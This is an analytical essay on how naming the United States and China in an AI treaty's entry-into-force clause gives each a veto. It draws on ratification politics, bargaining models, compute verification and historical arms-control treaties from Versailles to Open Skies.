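A state can ratify a treaty to bring it into force and then break it. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, allowed for this in an experiment with groups of ten. People who joined an agreement then chose privately whether to contribute as promised. An auditor checked each member with 80 per cent probability and fined anyone found not to have contributed.

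The fine was 6, and a member who cheated could expect to lose 4.8 but saved only 4. Members therefore had a financial reason to keep their word, yet about 30 per cent broke it. When the agreement needed six members, it formed in 53.8 per cent of rounds. Requiring all ten raised that to 88.5 per cent, and average contributions rose from about 2.5 to 6.3 units per group. Compliance rose from 68.4 to 71.3 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

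The threshold changed how many people joined but not how many kept their promises. An AI treaty would need inspections and penalties to make members keep theirs. The experiment also suggests that penalties that look sufficient on paper may not be in practice, although governments have lawyers and intelligence agencies to help them work out the odds.

### When a great power prefers the race

A named-state condition helps a government that would like to stop but fears its rival will not. Some AI developers describe their own position this way. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has said he is taking part in the race because he believes it would happen anyway.

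The condition gives no reason to join to a government that expects to win the AI race. In the example, each power gains a net 4 when both join. If one thinks winning the race is worth 6, it will stay out. A power that doubts the danger will also stay out. If it values each power's restraint at 1 instead of 4, it gets 2 from the treaty and gives up 4. If the condition names that power, its refusal also keeps the treaty from binding anyone else.

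American policy has at times fit this description. Vice President J.D. Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The talks with China in late 2026 may reflect a change, but neither side has agreed to slow down.

Scher replies that nobody can win such a race, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its builders along with everyone else, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents. A government that believed this would see no gain from racing to weigh against the 4. An entry-into-force clause cannot persuade a government of this, which would take evidence and politics.

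### Would China sign and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would welcome an AI treaty because it intends to break the rules. American courts and agencies would enforce the treaty at home, they write, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers ignored it. They add that because China is behind, it gains whenever everyone else slows down. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet conduct under Cold War arms control.

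If they are right, a clause naming China gives false assurance. The United States would wait for China to ratify as proof that the limits were mutual, but the treaty would then restrain only the side that meant to comply. In the example, if China joined but secretly carried on, it would gain 4 from American restraint, and the United States would give up 4 to receive 4.

The argument depends on cheating going undetected. Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. They point out that the same model can draft a legal document and then a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. They also cite leaks in existing export controls, including a case in Singapore in which prosecutors charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. According to the article, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this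 material, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

To enforce a cap on training, inspectors would have to find large groups of chips and check that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. They would not need to know what a finished model is doing, so the point about uses, though a good one, does not apply here. Scher thinks these checks are feasible for big data centres. One of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a town. New chips should be traceable because, by Scher's rough count, three factories in the world make the essential parts. Inspectors could also visit suspected sites at short notice, and whistleblowers could report hidden ones.

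Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors might limit the connections between groups of chips, which would make a large training run very inefficient but leave the chips usable for running existing models. They might also repeat a small part of the declared work elsewhere to see whether the results match. Scher describes research on these methods as early-stage.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative relies on some of the same facts. They want the United States and its allies to go as fast as possible while denying China chips, chip-making equipment and cloud access, and they believe strict controls could preserve the advantage for up to ten years. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, they should be able to count many of them under a treaty. But current tracking is poor. In the Singapore case, the men allegedly misled the server makers Dell and Supermicro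 about where the machines were going. Inspectors would also need China's consent to count chips at a factory there, which is a reason to want China in the treaty.

Scher acknowledges that small data centres would be hard to find, as would a secret government project that used a modest number of hidden chips and a few top scientists. A ban on AI research might be the hardest part to check. Inspectors could interview the one or two thousand technical staff at the leading companies, but this works only while people do most of the research. Scher warns that once AI systems do most of it, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was running models to do AI research, which looks much harder.

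On this evidence, a treaty could probably detect the largest violations but might well miss smaller ones. Whether that is enough depends on how much a hidden project could achieve with the chips it concealed, and that amount grows each year as algorithms need less computation. Waiting adds to the problem because, as Scher warns, a government that knew inspectors would arrive in a year might use the time to build a secret data centre. A treaty that waits for its last great power to ratify could give the others much longer.

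## How does naming states give each of them a veto?

If a treaty's entry-into-force clause names the United States and China, either can keep the treaty from taking effect by doing nothing. Either government can sign the treaty and praise it, yet never deposit an instrument of ratification, and it doesn't have to give a reason.

### Veto players

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, used the term "veto player" for any person or group that must agree to a change. He was writing about domestic politics, where the veto players might be an American president and the two houses of Congress, or the parties in a European coalition. A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, calls the set of changes that meet this test the winset. The winset is small when there are many veto players, when they want very different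 things and when each is united internally.

Suppose the United States would ratify any cap on training between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and China any cap between 10^25 and 10^27. They can agree on anything from 10^25 to 10^26. If the treaty also names a third state that insists on a cap of at least 5 × 10^25, the range shrinks to between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26. If it names a fourth that will accept nothing above 3 × 10^25, no cap satisfies all four, and the status quo of no treaty continues.

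Adding a state that would accept any cap from 10^24 to 10^27 to the list would not rule out any cap in that range. The number of named states is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is to bring the treaty into force. A close ally that shares Washington's views adds little disagreement, but it adds another parliament that may be slow to ratify.

The prospect of a veto can also weaken a treaty's text before anyone ratifies it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), a study of consensus decisions that draws on records from the Antarctic Treaty System, models a proposer who expects a veto and can ask for less until the reluctant party no longer wants to block. In the example above, China would accept no cap lower than 10^25, so drafters who wanted 10^24 would write 10^25. The cap would be ten times looser without anyone having used a veto.

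### Approval at home

Several groups within a named state can influence whether it joins a treaty. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes negotiators as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the legislators, ministries and interest groups whose approval they need at home. He calls the set of agreements that could get this approval a country's win-set. A treaty is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap. The countries must also approve the same text, so an amendment by one counts as a rejection unless the others accept it.

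Approval of a treaty need not be democratic. Putnam's examples include the Japanese military, which had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty in 1930. A clause that names two states therefore gives a veto to any body in either state that can prevent ratification.

A government may sign in good faith and then fail to win approval. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as opposed to deliberately breaking a promise. Other governments often can't tell the difference, and a leader who regrets signing can blame the legislature. This failure leaves the treaty with one fewer member if any sixty ratifications are enough, but it keeps the whole treaty from entering into force if the clause names that state.

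Difficulty ratifying a treaty at home can also strengthen a negotiator's position. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, find this effect in a formal model: a group that needs a larger majority to ratify gets a larger share of the gains. But Putnam adds that if a side's win-set, the range of agreements it could ratify, shrinks enough, no agreement is possible.

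Putnam also expects self-sufficient countries to have smaller win-sets, since most of their citizens lose little when talks fail. That is discouraging for an AI treaty, because the two countries it most needs to join are among the world's largest economies.

### How quickly the odds fall

Suppose the United States and China each have a 60 per cent chance of ratifying, and neither decision affects the other. The chance that both ratify is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. If the treaty instead required five states, each with an independent 80 per cent chance, the chance that all five ratify would be slightly lower, at 33 per cent. With 44 states, the number listed in the nuclear test-ban treaty, it would be only 41 per cent even if each state had a 98 per cent chance.

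For an even chance that every state named in a clause will ratify, each must be about 71 per cent likely to do so if the clause names two states, and about 98.4 per cent likely if it names 44.

The same multiplication applies inside each country. If an American president is 80 per cent likely to submit the treaty and the Senate is then 75 per cent likely to approve it, the United States is 60 per cent likely to ratify. All these percentages are invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real ones.

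### When one ratification changes the next

The decisions would not really be independent. If American ratification raised China's chance of ratifying to 90 per cent, the chance that both ratify would rise from 36 to 54 per cent. If each country had a 60 per cent chance overall, the joint chance could be as low as 20 per cent, if one tended to refuse when the other accepted, or as high as 60 per cent, if they always acted alike.

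The two governments' decisions on ratification are likely to be somewhat linked. If one ratified, the other would be less afraid of stopping alone. A serious AI accident could alarm both, and a crisis over Taiwan could turn both against the treaty.

Commitments by other governments can also help one side of a domestic argument. At the Bonn summit in 1978, West Germany promised extra spending worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and the United States promised to free its oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam found that a minority in each government already wanted what the other governments were demanding, and that this minority could not have won without the summit. Chinese officials who favoured limits on AI might likewise use American ratification to win their case. But the Bonn governments were allies discussing economic policy, and military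 rivals may help each other less.

### What the last state can charge

Once every other required state has ratified, the last one can ask for something in return for ratifying. The earlier ten-state example, in which the two great powers' restraint is worth far more than anyone else's, gives an idea of how much it could ask for. Each state gains 6 if all ten restrain themselves. If the treaty's clause names China and the other nine have ratified, those nine stand to gain a total of 54, all of which depends on China ratifying.

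China would gain 6 by ratifying without asking for anything in return. If the other states believed it might refuse to ratify, it could demand almost 54 more.

A small state could demand just as much if the clause named it. Its restraint is worth 0.25 to each of the other nine states, or 2.25 in total, so it could demand up to 24 times what it contributes.

These are upper limits, because a hold-out also loses its own 6 if the treaty fails, which makes its threat less believable, and the other nine would argue over who should pay. The nine could also write a new treaty without a small state that asked for too much, but they could not sensibly do that with China.

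*Links Are Not Enough* (Uchiyama 2026) reaches a similar result in a model of packages that would make countries' bilateral agreements consistent with one another. Requiring every participant to ratify has a large advantage. In data on trade agreements among 80 economies, the 47 participants in one such package would capture 92 per cent of its value, but they would pay for at most 14 per cent of it if the package applied only to those who ratified. However, if some countries are indispensable, countries bargain patiently and the target is ambitious, the indispensable countries split the whole gain equally and the rest get nothing.

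A country's size has little to do with whether it is indispensable. In Uchiyama's data, Ukraine and Costa Rica could each block the repair of the network, while Germany and France could not. Ukraine and Costa Rica had this power because of the pattern of their existing agreements, but treaty drafters can make any country indispensable by adding it to the list of states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect.

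Bargaining over what each state gets for joining also takes time. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models a negotiation in which each player first announces the smallest share it will accept. With some probability the announcement binds, and the player must then reject anything less. If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and the delay gets worse as the number of players grows. Requiring all but one to agree removes the delay, because anyone who asks for too much can be left out. That rule might help when a treaty names many states, but if it names only two, the treaty could enter into force with just one of them.

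NATO is a real example, because it cannot admit a new member until every existing member ratifies. Turkey delayed Sweden's membership for more than a year while it sought concessions from Sweden. PBS's *Turkey formally ratifies Sweden's NATO membership* reports that Turkey's ruling party described a tougher Swedish stance on Kurdish militants as key to its approval. Turkey also wanted American fighter jets. The State Department notified Congress in January 2024 that it had approved a $23 billion sale of F-16s to Turkey, hours after Turkey deposited its ratification in Washington (Lee 2024, *U.S. approves sale of fighter jets to Turkey and Greece*).

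Turkey still had to pay for the jets, so it gained only permission to buy them, which was worth less than $23 billion. The Biden administration already supported the sale, but a few members of Congress objected. They dropped their objections, so Turkey's delay seems to have helped it get past veto players in another country. Russia had similar leverage over the Kyoto Protocol when the treaty could not enter into force without Russian ratification.

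China might ask for an end to chip export controls in return for joining an AI treaty. The country leading the AI race might ask for more, because it would give up a better chance of winning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning could prefer a treaty, depending on the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe. If it didn't, the trailing state could offer it concessions.

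For example, suppose the treaty is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth 2, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race has a 25 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning otherwise, the leader expects 1.2 from racing and needs at least 0.2 extra to sign. The other side expects only 0.3 from racing, so it could give up as much as 0.7 and be no worse off than if it raced. If the risk of catastrophe were above 37.5 per cent, the leader would sign without any concession.

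### Ratification in the United States

Under the procedure described by the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Senate first considers the treaty's text, which senators can amend. It then votes on a resolution, which two-thirds of the senators present must support. Approval allows the president to ratify the treaty but does not require it.

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a United Nations convention on disability rights, which failed because the vote fell short of the two-thirds required. The Senate also rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999. But it can act quickly when both parties agree, and in August 2022 it approved NATO membership for Finland and Sweden by 95 votes to 1. No party has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so an AI treaty would need substantial support from both parties.

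A president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary majorities, as a congressional-executive agreement. Congress approved an interim limit on American and Soviet missiles this way in 1972, and it usually approves trade agreements this way too. Putnam describes how, after Congress refused to carry out part of an earlier trade deal, a 1974 law guaranteed such agreements a straight yes-or-no vote. Without a special procedure like this, opponents in the Senate can usually insist on 60 votes to end debate. That is still easier to reach than 67, although the House must agree as well.

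The president can also make some agreements alone. These executive agreements are quick to make but easy for a successor to abandon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was even less formal. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues) describes it as a political agreement designed to avoid the Senate, and President Trump later withdrew from it. A cap on AI training would probably need legislation anyway, because the government would need powers to inspect and punish private companies.

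Some members of Congress want to narrow these alternatives. GovInfo's *Treaties and Agreements* lists bills from 2025 that would require Senate ratification of any pandemic agreement from the World Health Assembly. A January 2026 bill would require the same for climate agreements. Congress Docket's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) shows no action on that bill since its referral to committee.

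If an AI treaty names the United States, the president always has a veto, but 34 senators have one only if the president submits the agreement to the Senate as a treaty. This is because the depositary needs a valid instrument of ratification and does not check how many senators supported it. Senators can also bargain over their votes. *The Ratification Premium*, an article on presidents and their domestic constraints, notes that leaders sometimes overcome opposition by making deals with other elites.

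### Ratification in China

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties, and the president then ratifies them in line with its decision. The committee has roughly 170 members and meets between the legislature's annual sessions. It quickly approved the Shanghai AI agreement in 2026.

The Communist Party controls the committee, so a vote is very unlikely to fail once the leadership has decided to ratify. The difficult part is reaching that decision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute Chinese delays to strategic calculation and to bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. Some treaties have stalled at this stage. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998, for example, and has not ratified it.

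Foreign governments can count likely votes in the US Senate, but they can see much less of an argument between Chinese ministries. So if a Chinese negotiator said that the military would never accept a certain inspection, other governments might not believe it even if it were true. China's leadership can also leave a treaty unratified for years without a public defeat.

China could act quickly, so it could more easily ratify last. It could wait for the Senate to finish, then ratify within months or ask for something more. American senators would expect this and might refuse to vote until China had ratified. Each country would then be waiting for the other, even though neither would be bound until both had joined.

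### Treaty design and the ratification gap

During a two-day research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for features of treaties that might explain why states sign but do not ratify. They used a database of 128 arms control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. They measured the ratification gap, the share of a treaty's signatories that had not ratified it. They put the gap at 28 per cent for the nuclear weapons prohibition treaty and 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty, though they note that newer United Nations records differ.

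They tested whether the gap was related to the number of verification mechanisms, to whether a treaty had ways to handle compliance and disputes, or to whether it had two parties or many. None of these relationships was statistically significant. Treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, so the results don't suggest that weaker inspections would win more ratifications.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that domestic politics is probably the main cause. The conclusion is plausible and the American cases support it, but it comes from other research and individual examples, not from their statistical tests. They also warn that a long wait makes a change of government more likely. In 2019, for example, President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw its signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had never ratified.

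The study did not test entry-into-force conditions, so its finding that design matters little can't settle whether naming states is wise. Its measure would also miss the main danger, because it counts all signatories equally. If 43 of 44 required states ratified, the ratification gap would be about 2 per cent, but the treaty would still not bind any of them.

### If the great powers can stay out anyway

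The United States and China could defeat a cap on AI by staying outside it, whether or not the treaty named them. BTW Media reported that 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a non-binding statement of principles, and that the United States and China both declined. What would a clause naming them add to the power they already have?

Naming states would also let any one of them stop the willing states from binding each other. The 35 countries in A Coruña could go ahead with their statement, and so could the governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions, which are weapons that scatter many small bombs. Talks on these weapons had stalled in a United Nations forum where any state could block a decision. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of states began a separate process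 in 2007, with an agreed goal, a two-year deadline and votes in place of consensus. The resulting convention has 111 signatories. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, so the convention would still not bind any state if its entry-into-force clause had named them.

Although Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions openly, Wan and colleagues believe the convention has made using them more damaging to a country's reputation, and they recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons. The approach suits a cap on AI training less well, because a state with no AI industry changes almost nothing by giving up large training runs. By contrast, a state that gives up cluster munitions can no longer harm civilians with them, whatever other states do.

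Some willing states could still achieve something without the great powers. Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines could agree to sell only to data centres open to inspection. They could also train inspectors and set up an organisation for the great powers to join later. But a clause that named the United States and China would keep the treaty from binding these states to any of this until both had ratified it.

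In the ten-state example, if the other nine states brought a treaty into force without China, each would gain 2, and China would gain 6 from their restraint while accepting none itself. If China then joined, each of the nine would gain 6 instead of 2, so its membership would be worth 36 to them in total. If the clause named China, the nine would gain nothing until it ratified, so its membership would be worth 54. Naming China would therefore give it a reason to join, but would also raise by half the most it could demand in return.

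## What happened to treaties whose named powers did join?

A treaty can take effect even if it gives great powers a veto over its entry into force. Each of the ten treaties below gave particular powers a special role in bringing it into force, and all ten took effect, after waits of between 66 days and nearly ten years.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Signed | In force | Wait | Important states outside at the start |
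|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 2 months | France, China |
| United Nations Charter | China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus a majority of the other signatories | 26 June 1945 | 24 Oct 1945 | 4 months | Germany, Italy, Japan |
| Treaty of Versailles | Germany and any three of the five principal Allied powers | 28 June 1919 | 10 Jan 1920 | 6½ months | United States |
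| Outer Space Treaty | Five governments, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union | 27 Jan 1967 | 10 Oct 1967 | 8½ months | France, China |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 18 states, including any three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States | 26 Oct 1956 | 29 July 1957 | 9 months | People's Republic of China |
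| Washington Naval Treaty | All five signatories: the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan | 6 Feb 1922 | 17 Aug 1923 | 18 months | None of the main naval powers |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 40 other signatories | 1 July 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | 20 months | France, China |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 22 governments, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union | 10 Apr 1972 | 26 Mar 1975 | 35 months | France, China |
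| START I | Exchange of ratifications between the parties, at first two and later five | 31 July 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | 40 months | None that it was meant to limit |
| Treaty on Open Skies | 20 states, including Canada, Hungary and every state that had to accept at least eight flights a year | 24 Mar 1992 | 1 Jan 2002 | 9 years 9 months | None of the required states |

Eight of these treaties could enter into force only if every power they named joined. The Treaty of Versailles and the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency could take effect without some of the powers they named.

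### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The 1963 Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Any state may join, but according to the text in the U.S. National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, its entry into force depends only on the three "Original Parties", the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. They signed on 5 August 1963, the US Senate approved the treaty on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October.

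The negotiations had taken far longer. Talks began in May 1955 in a United Nations subcommittee that also included Canada and France, and governments argued about verification for most of the next eight years. The three powers then drafted the final text in about ten days, according to the encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They managed this partly by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

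France and China never signed. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, a year after the treaty took effect, and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. France did so until 1974. If the treaty had required either country to ratify, it would never have entered into force, and the United States and the Soviet Union might have kept testing in the atmosphere. The treaty still greatly reduced radioactive fallout, because the three named powers had produced most of it.

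Every nuclear test that a country gives up reduces fallout, whatever other countries do. A halt to AI development would depend more on full participation if, as Scher and colleagues fear, a single outsider that kept going could eventually undo the whole benefit.

Each of the three original parties can also veto any amendment to the treaty. In August 1988 Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Yugoslavia and Venezuela proposed extending the ban to underground tests, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* describes. They won enough support to force a conference, but the treaty still permits underground tests.

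### Three more treaties that waited for the same powers

The Outer Space Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention could not enter into force until the same three countries joined. The treaties identify these countries by their role as depositaries.

The Outer Space Treaty was the quickest to enter into force. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, and it needed five ratifications in all. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States in the Exploration* (1968) shows that the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union all deposited theirs on 10 October 1967, so none of them had to go first. China did not join until the 1980s.

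The Non-Proliferation Treaty took longer to negotiate and ratify. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the chief difficulty for three years was an American plan to share nuclear forces with NATO allies, which the Soviet Union regarded as a way of giving West Germany access to the bomb. American and Soviet negotiators began private talks in the autumn of 1966 and had tentatively agreed on the central provisions by the end of the year. The United States then had to reassure its allies, and both powers had to satisfy the countries that would give up the bomb. The two powers sent the seventh draft to a General Assembly committee on 31 May 1968.

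Article IX required the three depositaries and forty other signatories to ratify. The treaty needed both groups because countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, in exchange for a promise from countries with nuclear weapons not to hand them over.

Sixty-two countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968, and President Johnson sent it to the Senate eight days later. In August the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the Senate adjourned without voting. President Nixon asked for approval the following February, and the Senate gave it on 13 March 1969. But Nixon did not ratify the treaty until 24 November, and the United States did not deposit its ratification until 5 March 1970, the day the treaty took effect. Nearly twelve of the twenty months between signing and entry into force came after the Senate's approval, so a forecast based on the Senate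 vote would have been almost a year early.

France and China already had nuclear weapons and did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, twenty-two years after it took effect. France announced that it would behave as though it had joined. China called the treaty discriminatory, according to *In the World*. The non-nuclear countries that had joined were still bound by their promises, but until 1992 France and China had no legal duty under the treaty to keep nuclear weapons from others.

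The Biological Weapons Convention took almost three years to enter into force even though neither superpower opposed it. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* traces the delay to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The committee held the convention back while it dealt with a dispute over whether the 1925 Geneva Protocol, a ban on chemical and biological warfare, covered herbicides and riot-control gas. The Ford administration took up both agreements again in late 1974. The committee and then the Senate approved the convention unanimously that December.

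The Biological Weapons Convention could not enter into force until the Soviet Union joined, yet the Soviet Union went on to violate it. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the country secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The convention had no formal inspections that might have detected it.

### The United Nations Charter

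Article 110 of the UN Charter (United Nations, 1945) required ratification by the Republic of China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and by a majority of the other signatories. Its list was much longer than the test ban's, yet the Charter took effect in four months.

The American, British and Soviet governments settled the most sensitive question, how the Security Council would vote, before most other countries joined the negotiations. They agreed on the voting rules in February 1945, according to the encyclopedia entry *Charter of the United Nations*. The conference that wrote the Charter opened in San Francisco on 25 April and finished two months later.

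The UN Charter gave each of the five named powers a permanent seat on the Security Council and a veto over its substantive decisions. Because the UN could not take enforcement action against any of them without that power's consent, they had little to fear from joining. The US Senate, which had refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles, approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2 within five weeks of the signing. It also helped that the five were allies at the end of a war. Three years later, when Soviet forces were blockading West Berlin, the same entry-into-force condition might well have taken much longer to meet.

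Although the government in Beijing took over China's seat in 1971, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council still have their vetoes. Nobody has been able to remove one because each of the five must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter.

The two-member council in the second MIRI draft would give the United States and China a similar privilege, which would make it easier for both to join. But a third country that later caught up in AI would probably need both countries' consent to get the same powers.

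### The Washington Naval Treaty

Of the ten treaties, this one is probably the closest parallel to a cap on advanced AI, because rival powers accepted limits on the weapons they valued most. The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships (the largest warships apart from aircraft carriers) each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each, according to the text on ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The United States, Britain and Japan also had to scrap ships, including some still under construction.

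The powers joined the Washington Naval Treaty because they feared what would happen without it. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes fears of a naval race like the one between Britain and Germany before the First World War, and growing tension over Japan's navy in the Pacific. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, but it gained some security because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications in many of their Pacific territories. Japan accepted the same restriction on many of its own islands.

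The treaty took effect only when all five powers had deposited their ratifications. From that date, navies had six months to make condemned ships unfit for combat and eighteen months to finish destroying them, so no navy had to give up ships while a rival was still deciding whether to join. The US Senate approved the treaty within two months of signature, but France's parliament approved it only in July 1923. The five governments deposited their ratifications that August.

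The terms for ending the treaty were also all-or-nothing. Article XXIII kept it in force until the end of 1936 and let any one power end it for all five with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. The United States, France and Britain negotiated a weaker successor in 1936, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, but Japan did not sign it.

This exit clause meant that no power could leave while its rivals stayed bound, so Japan's departure freed the other four to build as well. The disadvantage was that one government could end limits the others might have wanted to keep. The treaty lasted a little over thirteen years.

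### Starting without all the powers

The Treaty of Versailles could enter into force without every great power. Its final clauses, in the U.S. Department of State's *Miscellaneous provisions (Art. 434 to 440)*, required ratification by Germany and three of the five principal Allied powers (the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan).

Formally, this gave Germany a veto. But the Allies had kept Germany out of the negotiations, as the UK National Archives' *Record revealed* notes, and they maintained their wartime blockade until Germany ratified, eleven days after signing.

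The US Senate refused its consent to the Treaty of Versailles on 19 November 1919. Because the other four Allied powers had ratified, the treaty took effect without the United States on 10 January 1920. A clause requiring all five to ratify would have kept it from taking effect, since the United States never ratified.

Without the United States, the other governments then had to carry out a settlement that an American president had helped to design. The U.S. Department of State's *The United States and the Settlement* describes American diplomats attending Allied meetings as observers, with instructions at one conference to "express no opinion and take no action". In August 1921 the United States made a separate peace with Germany that gave it many of the rights it would have had under the Treaty of Versailles. It thus got much of what it wanted without accepting the treaty's obligations,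 an outcome that a named-state condition would prevent.

A similar clause worked better in the atomic energy statute. The statute, as reproduced by the NUS Centre for International Law, required eighteen ratifications, including at least three from a list of five countries, so it would have taken three of the five to stop the agency from opening. All five ratified in time. They had good reason to, because the statute reserved five places on the agency's board for the members most advanced in atomic technology.

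### How START I and Open Skies were delayed

The presidents of the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, a treaty to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons, on 31 July 1991. It was due to take effect when the two countries exchanged ratifications. By the end of that year the Soviet Union had dissolved, and its deployed weapons were in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, all four became parties to START I. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons.

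Russia's parliament approved START I in November 1992 but added the condition that Russia would not exchange ratifications until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belarus and Kazakhstan did so by February 1994, but Ukraine's parliament wanted compensation and security guarantees first. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia and receive fuel for its nuclear power stations.

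Ukraine finally joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Budapest on 5 December 1994, and START I took effect the same day. In return, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders. Russia broke that promise when it seized Crimea in 2014. A state that holds out can win concessions, but it may lose its leverage once it ratifies, and the other side may break its promises.

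As drafted, START I could enter into force before Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia later made Ukraine's joining a condition, which it could do because START I could not enter into force without Russia. The US Senate could add a similar condition to an AI treaty, for example by approving it only if another chipmaking country joined. A treaty that named two states in its entry-into-force clause could therefore end up depending on three or four.

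The Open Skies treaty allows its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. According to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*, it could not enter into force until it was ratified by the two depositaries, Canada and Hungary, and by every country obliged to accept eight or more flights a year, eleven states in total. Belarus was one of them because it shared a quota of 42 flights with Russia, so its ratification was as necessary as that of the United States.

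France ratified the Open Skies Treaty in July 1993 and Germany in January 1994, according to the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*. Ukraine did not ratify until 2000. Russia and Belarus deposited their ratifications on 2 November 2001, and the treaty took effect sixty days later. Governments had been applying parts of it provisionally since October 1993.

The countries with the largest flight quotas both left the treaty, the United States in November 2020 and Russia in 2021, according to the encyclopedia entry *Treaty on Open Skies*. The other members remain bound, but they can no longer fly over either country under the treaty.

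Delays like these would be especially damaging to a cap on AI training, because algorithms keep improving. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a cap of 10^24 FLOP that took effect twenty months after signing, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, would allow systems that would have needed about six times as much computation at signing. After a forty-month delay like START I's, they would have needed nearly forty times as much. Negotiators could write a falling cap into the treaty, but companies could still train systems above the cap until the treaty took effect.

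### What the quick treaties had in common

The treaties that took effect fastest required only a few named powers to join, but a short list did not guarantee speed. The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention required ratification by the same three countries, yet the convention took sixteen times as long to enter into force. It also needed nineteen other ratifications, but a US Senate committee occupied with another subject caused the delay.

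Agreement among the leading powers before signature seems to have mattered more. The Americans and Soviets settled the main terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before they presented a joint text to other governments, and they did the same with the Biological Weapons Convention. The times in the table are counted only from signature. The test ban entered into force two months after it was signed, but more than eight years after the first talks in 1955. If the United States and China signed an AI treaty, it might enter into force quickly, but in late 2026 they had only begun a dialogue.

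Benefits for the named powers helped in several cases. The UN Charter gave them permanent seats on the Security Council, the atomic energy agency's statute gave them places on its board, and the test ban treaty gave them a veto over amendments. But such privileges were not always necessary. The Outer Space Treaty gave its three depositaries no veto over amendments and still took effect in less than nine months.

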